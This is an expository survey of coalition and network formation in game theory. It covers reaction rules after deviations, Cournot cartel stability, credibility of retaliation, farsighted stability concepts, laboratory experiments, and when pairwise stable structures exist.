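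Suppose three players have one day each, and any two earn 2 for each day they work together. Each pair works together for half a day, so the total is 3 and each player gets 1. In effect, a day of anyone's time is worth 1. If player 1 takes a tenth of a day out of the project with player 3, that project earns 0.2 less. Player 3 still receives the old share first, so player 1 bears the whole loss of 0.2, while the tenth of a day is worth only 0.1 elsewhere.

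The general proof gives such prices for every player's resources. Deviators who scale back a project must make up its entire loss, including the part their partners' work would have earned, and the resources they withdraw are never worth that much elsewhere.

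## How does the same question arise when coalitions cannot overlap?

When coalitions are disjoint, a player who leaves one has no other projects with its former partners that they could end in response. Their next actions can still affect the player if there are externalities. For example, a firm that quits a cartel cares whether its former partners keep acting as one firm or start competing with each other.

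In *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, Hart and Kurz (1983) start from each player's payoff in each possible partition and ask which partitions will last. They propose four rules, called α, β, γ and δ, for what the other players do after a deviation.

### Falling apart or staying together

Under the γ rule, a coalition that loses a member falls apart and its remaining members each work alone. Under the δ rule, the remaining members stay together. Coalitions that lose nobody do not change under either rule.

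Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, gives an example with eight players in the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. Players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. Under γ, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 all end up alone, whereas under δ, players 1 and 2 remain a pair, as do players 5 and 6. Players 7 and 8 stay together under both rules.

Hart and Kurz get these rules from two versions of a game in which all players simultaneously name the coalition they want to be in. In the γ version, a coalition forms only if every member names it. In the δ version, players who name the same coalition end up together even if its other members named a different one. Suppose players 1 and 2 name the coalition of all three players, while player 3 names the coalition of players 2 and 3. Under γ all three end up alone, but under δ players 1 and 2 form a pair.

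In *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025) report the argument for the γ rule, which is that a coalition rests on an agreement among all its members that lapses when some withdraw. This fits a contract that needs every signature, while the δ rule fits a club that carries on when a member resigns. In *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, Bloch and van den Nouweland (2014) defend a rule of the δ type with axioms. They show that it is the only rule that both responds to how the outsiders were originally grouped and meets a condition they call subset consistency.

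If no coalition has more than two members, γ and δ are the same, because a player whose partner leaves is alone under either rule. This shared rule is standard in matching markets with externalities. Nicolò, Salmaso and Saulle (2026), in *Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities*, point out that some such assumption is necessary in these markets, because one can't determine whether a pair blocks without specifying how everyone else ends up matched.

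Neither γ nor δ lets players left behind in different coalitions join together. In an example from Bonifacio and colleagues, players 1 and 2 are a pair and so are players 3 and 4. Players 1 and 3 would like to pair up if players 2 and 4 then did the same, but they prefer the original pairs to leaving players 2 and 4 alone. Under both rules players 2 and 4 would end up alone, so players 1 and 3 don't move.

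### Three firms in one market

Ray and Vohra's cartel example is a Cournot market, meaning that competitors choose their output at the same time and the total determines the price. With the constant $K$ set to 1, each of $m$ coalitions earns $1/(m+1)^2$, shared equally among its members. With three firms, the payoffs are:

| Structure | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
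| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| All three separate | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Suppose all three firms are in the grand coalition and firm 3 leaves. Under γ, firms 1 and 2 also split up, so firm 3 gets 1/16, which is less than the 1/12 it had. Under δ, firms 1 and 2 stay together, so firm 3 faces only one competitor and gets 1/9, which is more. Two firms that leave together get 1/18 each if they stay a pair or 1/16 each if they separate, both less than 1/12. The grand coalition is therefore pairwise stable under γ but not under δ.

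A pair with one outsider is unstable under both rules, because either member can leave and get 1/16 instead of 1/18, and the one partner left behind can't regroup with anyone.

Three separate firms are stable under both rules. Each firm is already alone, so none has a coalition to leave, and if two merge, each one's profit falls from 1/16 to 1/18. All three would gain by merging together, but the rules only consider moves by one or two players.

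In larger markets, too, whether a firm gains by leaving the grand coalition depends on how the others react. With $n$ firms, each gets $1/(4n)$ in the grand coalition. A firm that leaves alone gets $1/9$ under δ, which is more if there are at least three firms. Under γ it gets $1/(n+1)^2$, which is always less, because $(n+1)^2-4n=(n-1)^2$ is positive.

Under δ, in fact, complete separation is the only pairwise stable structure with three or more firms. A firm that leaves a coalition of $s$ members goes from $1/(s(m+1)^2)$ to $1/(m+2)^2$. It gains if

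$$s>\left(\frac{m+2}{m+1}\right)^2.$$

If there was only one coalition, it had at least three members and the right-hand side is 2.25. Otherwise the right-hand side is less than 2. So someone leaves any coalition that has formed. The leaver adds just one competitor to the market and no longer has to share.

### What larger groups change

Hart and Kurz let groups of any size deviate, so limiting deviations to one or two players changes their concepts. Without the limit, three separate firms are unstable under both rules, because all three can merge. Abe proves that in a Cournot market with three or more firms, no structure is δ-stable in Hart and Kurz's sense, while the grand coalition is always γ-stable.

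The limit on how many players may deviate also matters under γ. Abe shows that a cartel of all firms but one is γ-stable only in markets with six or eight firms, but is stable in every market with five or more if only one or two players may deviate. If one firm leaves, the whole cartel dissolves and that firm gets $1/(n+1)^2$, which is no more than it got in the cartel when there are at least five firms. Two firms that leave do no better, and the outsider, which gets 1/9, doesn't want to join with any other firm.

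An agreed split into two halves breaks these cartels. Every member has to take part, because under γ anyone left behind ends up alone. The split leaves three coalitions in the market, so each half earns 1/16.

| Firms in the market | Cartel members | Each member's payoff | Payoff in the larger half after a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1/36 | 1/32 |
| 6 | 5 | 1/45 | 1/48 |
| 7 | 6 | 1/54 | 1/48 |
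| 8 | 7 | 1/63 | 1/64 |
| 9 | 8 | 1/72 | 1/64 |
| 10 | 9 | 1/81 | 1/80 |

With six or eight firms, the cartel has an odd number of members, and those who would end up in the larger half would lose slightly, so they refuse to split. With ten firms, the halves are also uneven, but the cartel has so many members that even the larger half gains. The same is true in every bigger market.

### Assuming the worst

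The α and β rules test whether deviators would gain even under the outsiders' most harmful reaction. They don't predict which reaction will occur, and they allow every outsider to regroup, including those whose own coalition lost nobody.

Under α, a group blocks if a single arrangement of its own members makes them all better off whatever the outsiders do. Under β, the group needs such an arrangement for each thing the outsiders might do, but it can use a different one each time, as if it chose after seeing what they did.

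Suppose players 1 and 2 now get 3 each, and the only outsiders are players 3 and 4. If players 3 and 4 are together, players 1 and 2 get 4 each as a pair and 2 each separately. If players 3 and 4 are separate, players 1 and 2 get 2 each as a pair and 4 each separately. Neither arrangement guarantees players 1 and 2 more than 3, so they can't block under α. They can block under β, because they choose their arrangement after they know what players 3 and 4 have done. A single deviator can only be alone, so α and β differ only for groups of two or more.

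Hart and Kurz defined all four concepts indirectly, by first constructing other games from the payoffs. Abe shows that one can compare partitions directly instead. Let $P$ be the current partition, $T$ the deviating group, $Q$ an arrangement of its members, $R$ an arrangement of everyone else, and $\varphi_i$ player $i$'s payoff. The group gains if

$$\varphi_i(Q\cup R)>\varphi_i(P)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } T.$$

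| Rule | When $T$ blocks $P$ |
|---|---|
| α | Some $Q$ brings a gain for every $R$ |
| β | For every $R$, some $Q$ brings a gain |
| γ | Some $Q$ brings a gain when the members that $T$ left behind are all alone and other coalitions are unchanged |
| δ | Some $Q$ brings a gain when each old coalition continues without its members in $T$ |

In a market with five firms, whether a coalition structure is stable can depend on the rule used. Suppose firms 1, 2 and 3 form one coalition and get 1/27 each, while firms 4 and 5 form another. If firm 1 leaves, it gets 1/16 under δ, because there are then three coalitions. Under γ, firms 2 and 3 split up and firm 1 gets 1/25, still an improvement. Under α and β, firm 1 has to consider that firms 4 and 5 might split up too, which would leave it with 1/36. Abe finds that this structure is α- and β-stable but neither γ- nor δ-stable.

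Every γ-stable or δ-stable structure is β-stable, and every β-stable structure is α-stable. Which of γ-stability and δ-stability implies the other depends on the externalities. If mergers among outsiders never harm anyone else, as in the Cournot market, every δ-stable structure is γ-stable. If such mergers never help anyone else, every γ-stable structure is δ-stable. In both cases α-stability and β-stability are equivalent, because the same reaction is worst for the deviators whatever they do among themselves, so they can plan for it. Abe's proofs take one deviating group at a time, so these inclusions also hold for pairwise stability.

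### When a stable structure exists

Abe also gives conditions that guarantee a stable structure. Suppose that whenever coalitions merge, each has at least one member who doesn't lose. Then the grand coalition is stable under all four rules. If a group left and all its members gained, merging everyone again would make every member of that group worse off, which the condition rules out. This argument holds for any externalities.

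The arrangement in which everyone works alone is stable under all four rules if two other conditions hold: mergers never help outsiders, and any group that forms while everyone else is alone has at least one member who gains nothing from it.

It is harder to guarantee stability when mergers hurt those who merge and help everyone else. In Abe's example with four players, the payoffs depend only on the sizes of the coalitions:

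| Structure | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All four together | 1 each |
| Three together, one alone | 2 each for the three, 7 for the other |
| Two pairs | 5 each |
| One pair, two alone | 3 each for the pair, 6 each for the others |
| All alone | 4 each |

No structure is γ- or δ-stable if any group may deviate. Everyone working alone is pairwise stable under both rules, because two players who pair up see their payoffs fall from 4 to 3 each. But all four players can agree to form two pairs and get 5 each. Any one of them can then get 6 by leaving their pair. The players in the remaining pair then get only 3 each, so they want to separate too.

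Abe shows that in some games of this kind, if no player gains by leaving alone under δ, the structure is stable under all four rules against groups of any size. The result requires that mergers never harm outsiders, and that whenever some coalitions break up completely, at least one of their members doesn't lose. The four-player game fails the second requirement because everyone loses when both pairs break up.

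### Hoping for the best

Deviators may also be optimistic about what the outsiders will do. Abe (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Externalities*, compares three expectations for a group that leaves to form a single coalition. Pessimists move only if they would gain however the outsiders regrouped, optimists move if some regrouping would make them all better off, and those with what Abe calls a projective view expect the δ reaction. The optimistic core lies inside the projective core, which lies inside the pessimistic core. (This optimism is about how outsiders regroup. In Chalkiadakis and colleagues' optimistic reaction, it is about what a reduced project still pays.)

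Abe applies these ideas to majority voting. A coalition's power is the chance that its votes complete a majority when the coalitions join in random order, and its members share this power equally. With three voters, a pair has all the power, so its members get 1/2 each and the outsider gets nothing. If all three voters form one coalition, or each stays alone, each gets 1/3. A pair with one outsider is in all three cores, because the pair's members already have the most they can get and the outsider can't do anything alone.

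With five or more voters, the optimistic core is empty. For five, deviations by one or two players are enough to show this. A voter who leaves a coalition can hope that the other four form two pairs. Any two of the three coalitions would then have a majority, so the lone voter would have 1/3 of the power. Among voters who share a coalition, only members of a group of three already have that much. This rules out every structure except a group of three with two lone voters and five lone voters. In both, two lone voters can pair up and hope that the other three are alone, which would give them 1/4 each instead of 0 or 1/5.

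Brânzei, Michalak and colleagues (2012), in *Matching Games with Additive Externalities*, apply the one-or-two-player limit directly to a two-sided market in which players care about everyone's matches. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose there are two firms and two workers, and each match lowers its two members' payoffs by 1 and raises the other two players' payoffs by 10 each. If nobody is matched, a firm and a worker who match lose 1 each, so the empty matching is pairwise stable if they expect no reaction. If all four form two matches, each gets 9, but this matching isn't stable because a player who cuts their own match gets 10.

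Optimism removes this gap between pairs and larger groups. A firm and a worker can match, hoping that the other two will do the same, and expect 9 each. Brânzei and colleagues prove that, when each player has at most one partner and every deviator must strictly gain, an optimistic individual or pair can block any outcome that a larger optimistic group can block. This is because a member of the larger group can deviate alone or with one partner and hope that the others carry out the rest of the plan.

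The proof works only if deviators can also hope that outsiders will link with them. In Abe's version, outsiders regroup only among themselves, so two Cournot firms that merge can't expect the third to join them. Three separate firms therefore pass even an optimistic pairwise test.

In some games, expectations about how outsiders will react make no difference. Bonifacio and colleagues study players who care first about which coalition they are in, and consider the other coalitions only to break ties. Whether such a player gains by changing coalition doesn't depend on what the outsiders do. For Cournot firms it does. A firm gets 1/12 in the grand coalition and either 1/9 or 1/16 on its own, depending on what the other two do, so it can gain or lose by leaving.

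### Regrouping and retaliation

The γ and δ rules are assumptions about how abandoned players regroup among themselves, while conservative and refined reactions are assumptions about whether the work that deviators still share with others continues. So γ is not the counterpart of a conservative reaction, nor δ of a refined one, even though γ deters more deviations than δ in the Cournot market.

When coalitions are disjoint, a deviator keeps no work shared with non-deviators, so conservative, sensitive and refined reactions are equivalent. Without externalities, γ and δ are equivalent to each other, because deviators don't care how others regroup. Ackerman and Brânzei's coin model has no externalities, since only what happens to shared papers matters to a deviator.

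A deviator also never gets more under a conservative reaction than under a refined one, but it can get more under γ than under δ. Suppose three parties each get 3 from governing together. A party that leaves gets 4 if the other two split up, but only 1 if they stay together and shut it out. Each party would therefore leave under γ and stay under δ, the opposite of what a Cournot firm does.

If coalitions overlap and there are externalities, both retaliation and regrouping matter. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model with two separate pairs, players 2 and 3 gain nothing from starting a paper together if their old partners retaliate by withdrawing from the existing papers. Regrouping can also deter them. If the old partners keep the existing papers but start a new one with each other, they have less time for players 2 and 3, who each end up with 2.5 instead of their original 3.

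## Would the remaining players carry out the assumed reaction?

A reaction rule is an assumption, so the players who are supposed to react never choose whether to follow it. A threat to retaliate is credible if the player would want to carry it out after the deviation. We can check this by comparing what an abandoned partner earns with and without retaliating.

### When retaliation pays and when it costs

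In the two-player rotation at a share of 0.8, suppose player 1 leaves the paper on which they are second author. Player 2 is second author on the remaining shared paper and receives 0.8 from it, but would receive 1 from a solo paper. Player 2 therefore ends the shared paper out of self-interest, so the threat that sustains the rotation is credible.

This doesn't depend on the exact share. A second author gets $4(1-\varphi)$ and a solo author gets 1, so player 1 is tempted to leave only when player 2 would also rather work alone. The refined reaction is the implausible one here, because it assumes player 2 would keep writing a paper that gives them less than working alone.

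The same reasoning applies to the rotation among three players. It was unstable under a sensitive reaction because player 2 kept working with player 1 after player 1 left player 3. But player 2 is second author on their joint paper and would also earn more alone. If player 2 also leaves for that reason, player 1 ends with 2 instead of 4.2.

Retaliation is harder to justify when the abandoned partner still has something to lose. Suppose players 1 and 2 each have two coins of size 1 and share two papers, credit is split equally, and $d$ is 2. Player 3 has one coin of size 1.2 and works alone. Player 1 considers moving a coin into a paper with player 3, which would earn $2.2^2 = 4.84$, or 2.42 each.

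| Structure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair: players 1 and 2 share two papers | 4 | 4 | 1.44 | 9.44 |
| Chain: player 1 shares one paper with each of the others | 4.42 | 3 | 2.42 | 9.84 |
| Break-up: player 2 ends the paper with player 1 | 3.42 | 2 | 2.42 | 7.84 |

Under a refined reaction, players 1 and 3 end up in the chain and both gain, so they block the pair. Under a sensitive reaction, they end up in the break-up, where player 1 gets 3.42 instead of 4, so the pair is stable. But player 2 has already lost 1 to the deviation, and to carry out this threat, player 2 would have to swap a paper worth 2 for a solo paper worth 1.

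The threat also protects the pair, even though the players earn only 9.44 in total under it and would earn 9.84 under the chain, the most possible with these five coins. If credit were money, players 1 and 3, who together would gain 1.40 from moving to the chain, could pay player 2 for the loss of 1 and still gain. In the two-player rotation the threat does some good, because the players earn 8 together and would earn only 6 after one of them left a paper.

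### Why might a partner punish at a cost?

One defence of the assumed reaction is that player 2 may not trust player 1 to finish the paper they still share. Suppose player 2's coin in that paper earns 2 if player 1 stays and nothing if player 1 walks out halfway. Working alone for a certain 1 is then better if player 1 is more likely than not to walk out.

In this example, though, player 2 has little reason to expect that. Player 1 left for a better offer, and player 3 has no coins left to make another. Distrust is also a poor argument for a sensitive reaction in particular, because a partner who lost nothing has learnt as much about player 1's reliability as player 2 has. Distrust would therefore justify a conservative reaction, in which everyone stops working with player 1.

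Concern for reputation could also lead players to carry out the reaction. Suppose player 2 has the same arrangement with several other people and loses a payoff of 1 whenever one of them leaves. Player 2 then recovers the loss from punishing player 1 if the punishment stops at least one of them from leaving. This works only if the others see the punishment and understand the reason for it.

The defence also faces what game theorists call the chain-store paradox. When only one partner remains, player 2 has nobody left to deter and so won't punish. The last partner can predict this, so punishing the second-to-last partner wouldn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The defence still works if nobody knows which partner is the last, or if the others suspect that player 2 enjoys revenge.

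A third reason to punish is that the players may deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they earn the payoffs in the table every month. Player 2 earns 1 less than in the chain during a month in the break-up, and 1 more during each later month in the pair. A one-month punishment is therefore worthwhile if it brings player 1 back for more than a month.

But during that month both players could gain immediately by restarting just one paper. Player 1 would go from 3.42 to 4.42 and player 2 from 2 to 3, and they would be in the chain, which the punishment was meant to prevent. The threat works only if player 2 would refuse to restart the paper.

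Appealing to repetition can also justify almost any outcome. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, studied two games in which three players form links and collect payoffs continuously. They show that every possible network, including the one with no links, can result from strategies that no player wants to depart from at any stage.

### Working out reactions from later moves

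One can derive the reaction instead of assuming it, by letting the remaining players respond in their own interest and letting the deviators foresee that response. A farsighted player judges a deviation by where later moves will lead. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2010) point out in *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* that the γ and δ rules matter less for such players, because the analysis determines the reactions.

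Vartiainen (2010), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, describes what the literature calls the prediction problem. To know whether a deviation benefits the players who make it, one must know which moves it will trigger. But whether those moves benefit the players who make them depends in turn on the moves that follow, and there may be no last move from which to work backwards.

Most theories start from a farsighted improving path, a sequence of structures in which some group makes each move. The members of that group compare the structure they are leaving with the one at the end of the path, and ignore everything in between. If the path runs from $p_1$ to $p_K$ and group $S_k$ makes the move away from $p_k$, then

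$$V_i(p_K)\geq V_i(p_k)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S_k,$$

where $V_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, and at least one member must be strictly better off. Some authors require every member to be strictly better off.

Herings and colleagues use the three-firm market from earlier, with payoffs of 12 each together, 9 each apart, or 8, 8 and 16 when two firms merge. Suppose all three are together and firm 3 leaves:

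1. Firm 3 goes from 12 to 16, while firms 1 and 2 fall to 8 each.
2. Firm 1 leaves firm 2, and all three now earn 9.
3. All three merge again and earn 12.

The last two moves form an improving path. Firm 1 gets 8 before it separates from firm 2 and 12 at the end, and each of the three firms gets 9 before the final merger and 12 after it. Firm 3 ends where it started, so it has no reason to leave if it expects this path. Firms 1 and 2 separate because each gets 9 apart and only 8 together, so the γ rule matches what they would choose themselves. If at most two firms can move together, the final merger is impossible and firm 3 ends with 9 instead of the 12 it would get by staying.

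Farsighted players also have a reason to stay in the two-player rotation, even though no structure in that game was stable under a refined reaction. If player 1 leaves a paper, the resulting cycle leads back to a new rotation, so player 1 ends with 4 again.

### Which structures survive?

Michael Chwe proposed the largest consistent set in 1994. *Farsightedness and Cautiousness in Coalition Formation* (Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2003) describes it as a procedure that starts with all structures and removes some in each round. A deviation can end at the structure it creates or at any structure that an improving path reaches from there. The procedure removes a structure if some group could deviate from it and be better off at every possible ending that has not yet been removed. It repeats this step until it can remove no more structures.

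In the three-firm market, the first round eliminates the structures with a two-firm cartel, because either member can leave and will end with 9 or 12 instead of 8. Complete separation survives this round because firms that merge might fear that one of them will leave and reduce the others to 8. In the next round, two-firm cartels are no longer possible endings, so firms no longer have that fear and separation is eliminated too, leaving only the full cartel.

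A structure stays in Chwe's set if every deviation from it could lead to an outcome, also in the set, that leaves some of the deviators no better off. This test can keep too many structures. In an example from Herings and colleagues, four players get 6 each when all work together and 5 each in two pairs. If only three work together, they get 4 each and the outsider gets 8. The two pairs remain in the set even though everyone would prefer to work together, because one player might leave after the merger and reduce the others to 4. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch describe the set as good for ruling structures out with confidence, but less good for identifying the stable ones.

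They also object that Chwe's set keeps some structures that a player could leave without any risk. In their example, player 1 gets a payoff of 1 in a group of three and considers leaving. Later moves will bring player 1 either the same payoff or a better one. Chwe's set still keeps the original group, because player 1 might only get 1 again.

The unfair arrangement of 12 joint papers, which gives player 1 only 12 and gives 36 to player 2, has the same feature. If player 1 ends all the papers, each player gets 12 alone. They might then agree on a fair rotation worth 24 each, or return to the old arrangement if player 1 accepts it despite being indifferent. The possible return keeps the old arrangement in Chwe's set when indifferent players go along with a move.

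Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's cautious version removes such structures. Deviators assign some positive probability to every surviving ending, and a structure is removed if they would gain on average whatever those probabilities are. The cautious set can be empty, but Chwe's set is never empty when the number of structures is finite. In cartel games like the one above, with any number of firms, the cautious set contains only the full cartel.

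Herings and colleagues instead look for a set of structures that the players will reach and then not leave. A set is farsightedly stable if it meets three conditions:

- Any deviation out of the set could lead back into it, at an ending where the deviators don't gain.
- From every structure outside the set, an improving path leads into it.
- No smaller set within it meets the first two conditions.

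At least one such set always exists, because the set of all structures meets the first two conditions and therefore has a smallest subset that also meets them. But there may be several such sets. In the three-firm market, the full cartel forms one farsightedly stable set by itself, and the other four structures together form another. Every structure is therefore in one of the two sets, so the theory rules none out unless there is some reason to choose between the sets.

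Herings and colleagues first developed this idea for networks, using pairwise moves, so each step on an improving path adds or cuts one link. A player cuts a link if they will be better off at the end of the path. Two players add a link if neither will be worse off at the end and at least one will be better off. This adds foresight to the narrow pairwise test, although players can drop old links in later steps.

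### Which ending should a deviator expect?

A deviation can lead to several endings, and an improving path shows only that one of them is possible. Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, argue that the standard theories choose between these endings arbitrarily. They compare Chwe's set with the older farsighted stable set, which goes back to John Harsanyi. No improving path leads from one structure in a farsighted stable set to another, and every structure outside the set has an improving path to one inside it.

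In their example, player 1 gets 1 and can hand the next move to player 2, who then chooses between two final outcomes. One gives each player 10, and the other gives 0 to player 1 and 20 to player 2. Player 2 would choose the second, so player 1 should not move. But the starting point isn't in the farsighted stable set, because there is a path to the outcome that gives both players 10, even though player 2 would have to make a mistake to follow it.

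If player 2's payoffs are changed so that player 2 gets 20 from the outcome that is good for player 1 and 10 from the other, player 1 should move. But the starting point remains in Chwe's set, because player 2 could conceivably choose the worse outcome. The first theory is too optimistic and Chwe's is too pessimistic because neither requires player 2 to choose the better of two available moves.

The theories can also rely on contradictory expectations. Suppose players 1 and 2 start in different situations but can each move to the same intermediate state, where player 3 makes the final move. Player 3 is indifferent between two options, one that rewards player 1 and one that rewards player 2. Both starting points fall outside the farsighted stable set because each player expects player 3 to choose the option that rewards them, but these expectations can't both be correct.

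Dutta and Vohra's remedy gives all players the same expectation about what happens next in each structure. If the players expect a structure to last, no group may have a profitable move from it. If they expect a group to move, the move must benefit all its members, and the group must have no other move that all of them would prefer.

These conditions allow two answers when applied to the pair, the chain and the break-up. In the break-up, players 1 and 2 both want to work together again. They can restart both papers, which gives them 4 each, or only one, which gives 4.42 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Player 1 prefers to restart one paper and player 2 prefers to restart both, so we could reasonably expect either.

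If everyone expects them to restart both papers, player 2 gains by retaliating, falling temporarily from 3 to 2 but then rising to 4. Player 1 foresees this and stays in the pair. If everyone expects them to restart only one paper, player 2 gains nothing by retaliating, since it only gets back to 3, so player 1 leaves and the chain lasts. The threat is therefore credible if the players expect it to work, but these conditions don't determine whether they will.

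Expectations may also depend on how the players reached a structure. Dutta and Vohra rule this out, but Vartiainen allows it and shows that a process of moves can then always come to an end, even in games where every structure is open to a deviation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3 and player 3 prefers player 1. Suppose also that they expect any deviation from a settled pair to provoke exactly one more.

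If players 1 and 2 are the settled pair and player 2 leaves for player 3, player 3 then leaves for player 1, and the process stops with player 2 alone. Player 2 foresees this and stays. The players' reactions must depend on history, because players 2 and 3 would stay together if they had been the settled pair from the start. Vartiainen proves that every outcome such a process can reach is in Chwe's set, so allowing for history doesn't restore any outcome that Chwe's procedure eliminates.

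Another objection is that players on an improving path compare the ending with what they have now. Dekel (2023), in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, argues that they should compare it with what will happen if they don't move. Suppose a player earns 5 but knows that a partner is about to leave, which would reduce this to 1. By moving first, the player can end with 3. The definition of an improving path rules out this move because 3 is less than 5, even though the player would get only 1 by not moving.

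All these theories also require a lot of reasoning from the players. Even five players can form networks of 34 different shapes, as *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) notes. *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2014) therefore studies how stability depends on the degree of farsightedness.

The prediction can change when players have limited foresight. *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2021) studies firms that form research partnerships. If the firms are fully farsighted, the theory predicts two groups of connected firms, the larger with three-quarters of all firms. That network is not stable when foresight is limited, but two groups of nearly equal size are stable whenever firms look at least two steps ahead.

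### What people do in the laboratory

Two experiments tested how far ahead people look when they form links. *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2016) reports the first, and *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* (Mantovani, 2012) describes an earlier analysis in detail. The 288 participants played in 72 groups of four. Each group started with no links, and at each stage a computer picked a random pair, who could form a link or cut an existing one. The game ended when all four players were satisfied, or by chance after stage 25. Payment depended only on the final network, and each group played three times.

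With no links, everyone got 20. The first link reduced the two players who formed it to 2 each, so myopic players would never start. The researchers varied the other payoffs in three treatments, so that farsighted players would end in different networks:

- In the first treatment, they would link every pair, for 40 each.
- In the second, three players would form a triangle for 47 each and leave the fourth with 20.
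- In the third, they would form a line, in which the two players at the ends get 48 each and the two in the middle get 26.

In the first two treatments, about 70% of groups ended in the farsighted network by the third game, and fewer than 20% ended with no links. In the third treatment, only about 20% reached the farsighted prediction and half ended with no links.

Mantovani attributes the difference to the line's vulnerability to a deviation only two steps long. A player in the middle can cut a link in the hope that someone else will take over the middle position, which would raise the deviator's payoff from 26 to 48. Groups in the third treatment formed a line 42 times but finished there only ten times. Unequal payoffs don't explain the difference, because the triangle's payoffs were unequal too. Participants seem to have seen the opportunity without looking far enough ahead to see that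 others could respond in kind.

The individual choices support the same conclusion. Myopia accounts for a little over 60% of choices during most of the game. Allowing two steps of foresight adds about 15 percentage points, a third step adds about 10, and further steps add little. But part of this increase is automatic, since a longer horizon makes more moves count as farsighted.

Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues first presented the experiment in *Myopic or Farsighted?* (2011), when they had run only the first treatment, in which farsightedness does well. They added the other two treatments in 2012, and the third changed the conclusion.

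Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's experiment put participants in groups of three and paid them every second for 30 seconds. Participants could form and cut links at any time, and played 20 rounds with changing partners. Each of the two games had 72 participants. The table gives the payoffs and the chance that a network in place at one payment was still there at the next.

| Network | Payoffs in game I | Chance of staying | Payoffs in game II | Chance of staying |
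|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 30, 30 and 6 | 68% | 30, 30 and 6 | 89% |
| Two links | 32 in the centre, 17 at each end | 45% | 18 in the centre, 24 at each end | 52% |
| Three links | 22 each | 92% | 22 each | 79% |

In game I, only the network with three links is pairwise stable in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense. A linked player in a one-link network can raise their payoff from 30 to 32 by adding a link to the outsider. But the other two players then gain by linking with each other, and everyone gets 22. A farsighted player would therefore not add the second link.

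In game II, the one-link networks are pairwise stable, but the three-link network isn't, because a player in it can go from 22 to 24 by cutting a link. The player left in the centre then has 18 and can get 30 by cutting one of the two remaining links. The first player ends with 30 or 6, depending on which link the centre player cuts, so only a cautious farsighted player would keep all three links in place.

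The pairwise stable networks lasted best in both games, although the two games differ only in the payoffs for two links. Farsightedness still mattered, since each network that only foresight could protect was more likely than not to survive another second. This wasn't clearly true of any two-link network. In game I, the chance that a one-link network survived rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 74% in the last ten, so participants seem to have learnt to leave it alone.

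A 68% chance of remaining each second is still low, since only about 2% of one-link networks would last ten more seconds if it applied equally to every group. But 4% lasted for at least 15 payments, far more than a constant rate would produce, which suggests that some groups stayed with one link while most moved on. The survey *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) gives a similar interpretation of the 2016 evidence, in which participants differed and their behaviour often fell between myopia and full foresight.

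Neither experiment tests retaliation between partners who share several projects. The closest evidence comes from cases in game II where one player cut a link in the three-link network and the player left in the centre then cut another. The central player got 30 whichever link they cut, so they could punish the first player without lowering their own payoff. The first player benefited in 45% of these cases and was cut off in the rest. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan point out that this is too close to an even split to tell punishment from random choice. Even so, the first player did worse on average in these cases than by staying in the three-link network, since a 45% chance of 30 and a 55% chance of 6 average 16.8, compared with 22 for staying.

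## When does a pairwise stable structure exist, and how hard is it to find?

Some games have no pairwise stable structure. Ackerman and Brânzei prove this with an example from their coin model, in which three players have one coin each, of sizes 2.6, 1.8 and 1. As in earlier examples, $d$ is 2 and the first author gets 80% of the credit. The table gives each player's payoff alone and with each possible partner.

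| Player | Alone | With the heavy player | With the middle player | With the light player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (2.6) | 6.76 | – | 15.49 | 10.37 |
| Middle (1.8) | 3.24 | 3.87 | – | 6.27 |
| Light (1) | 1 | 2.59 | 1.57 | – |

Everyone prefers any partner to none. But the heavy player most wants the middle one, the middle player wants the light one, and the light player wants the heavy one. Some pair therefore blocks each of the four possible structures:

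- If everyone works alone, any two players gain by teaming up.
- If the heavy and middle players are together, the middle player leaves for the light one and goes from 3.87 to 6.27, while the light player goes from 1 to 1.57.
- If the middle and light players are together, the light player leaves for the heavy one and goes from 1.57 to 2.59, while the heavy player goes from 6.76 to 10.37.
- If the light and heavy players are together, the heavy player leaves for the middle one and goes from 10.37 to 15.49, while the middle player goes from 3.24 to 3.87.

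When players have only one coin each, no reaction rule can produce a stable structure, but changing the credit share can. With these coins, the cycle arises only when the first author's share is between about 0.71 and 0.83. Below that range, the middle player prefers the heavy player, so those two stay together. Slightly above it, the middle player would rather work alone than be second author to the heavy player, who then pairs with the light player instead.

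As noted earlier, a fixed rule for author order guarantees a stable structure when all coins are the same size. Suppose three equal players have coins of size 1, the share is 0.7, and the player with the lower number always comes first. A first author gets 2.8, a second author 1.2 and a solo author 1. The structure in which players 2 and 3 work together and player 1 works alone is stable, because anyone who joined player 1 would be second author and get at most 1.2, and players 2 and 3 each get at least that already. If authors could agree on the order instead, no structure would be stable. The second author in any pair could become first author by working with the player left out. That would raise the second author's payoff from 1.2 to 2.8 and the other player's from 1 to 1.2.

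### Why equal credit always works

When authors share credit equally, a stable structure always exists, whatever the coin sizes, and a simple procedure finds one. It takes the two heaviest unplaced players and pairs them if both do at least as well together as alone. Otherwise, the heavier one works alone. The procedure then repeats with whoever is left.

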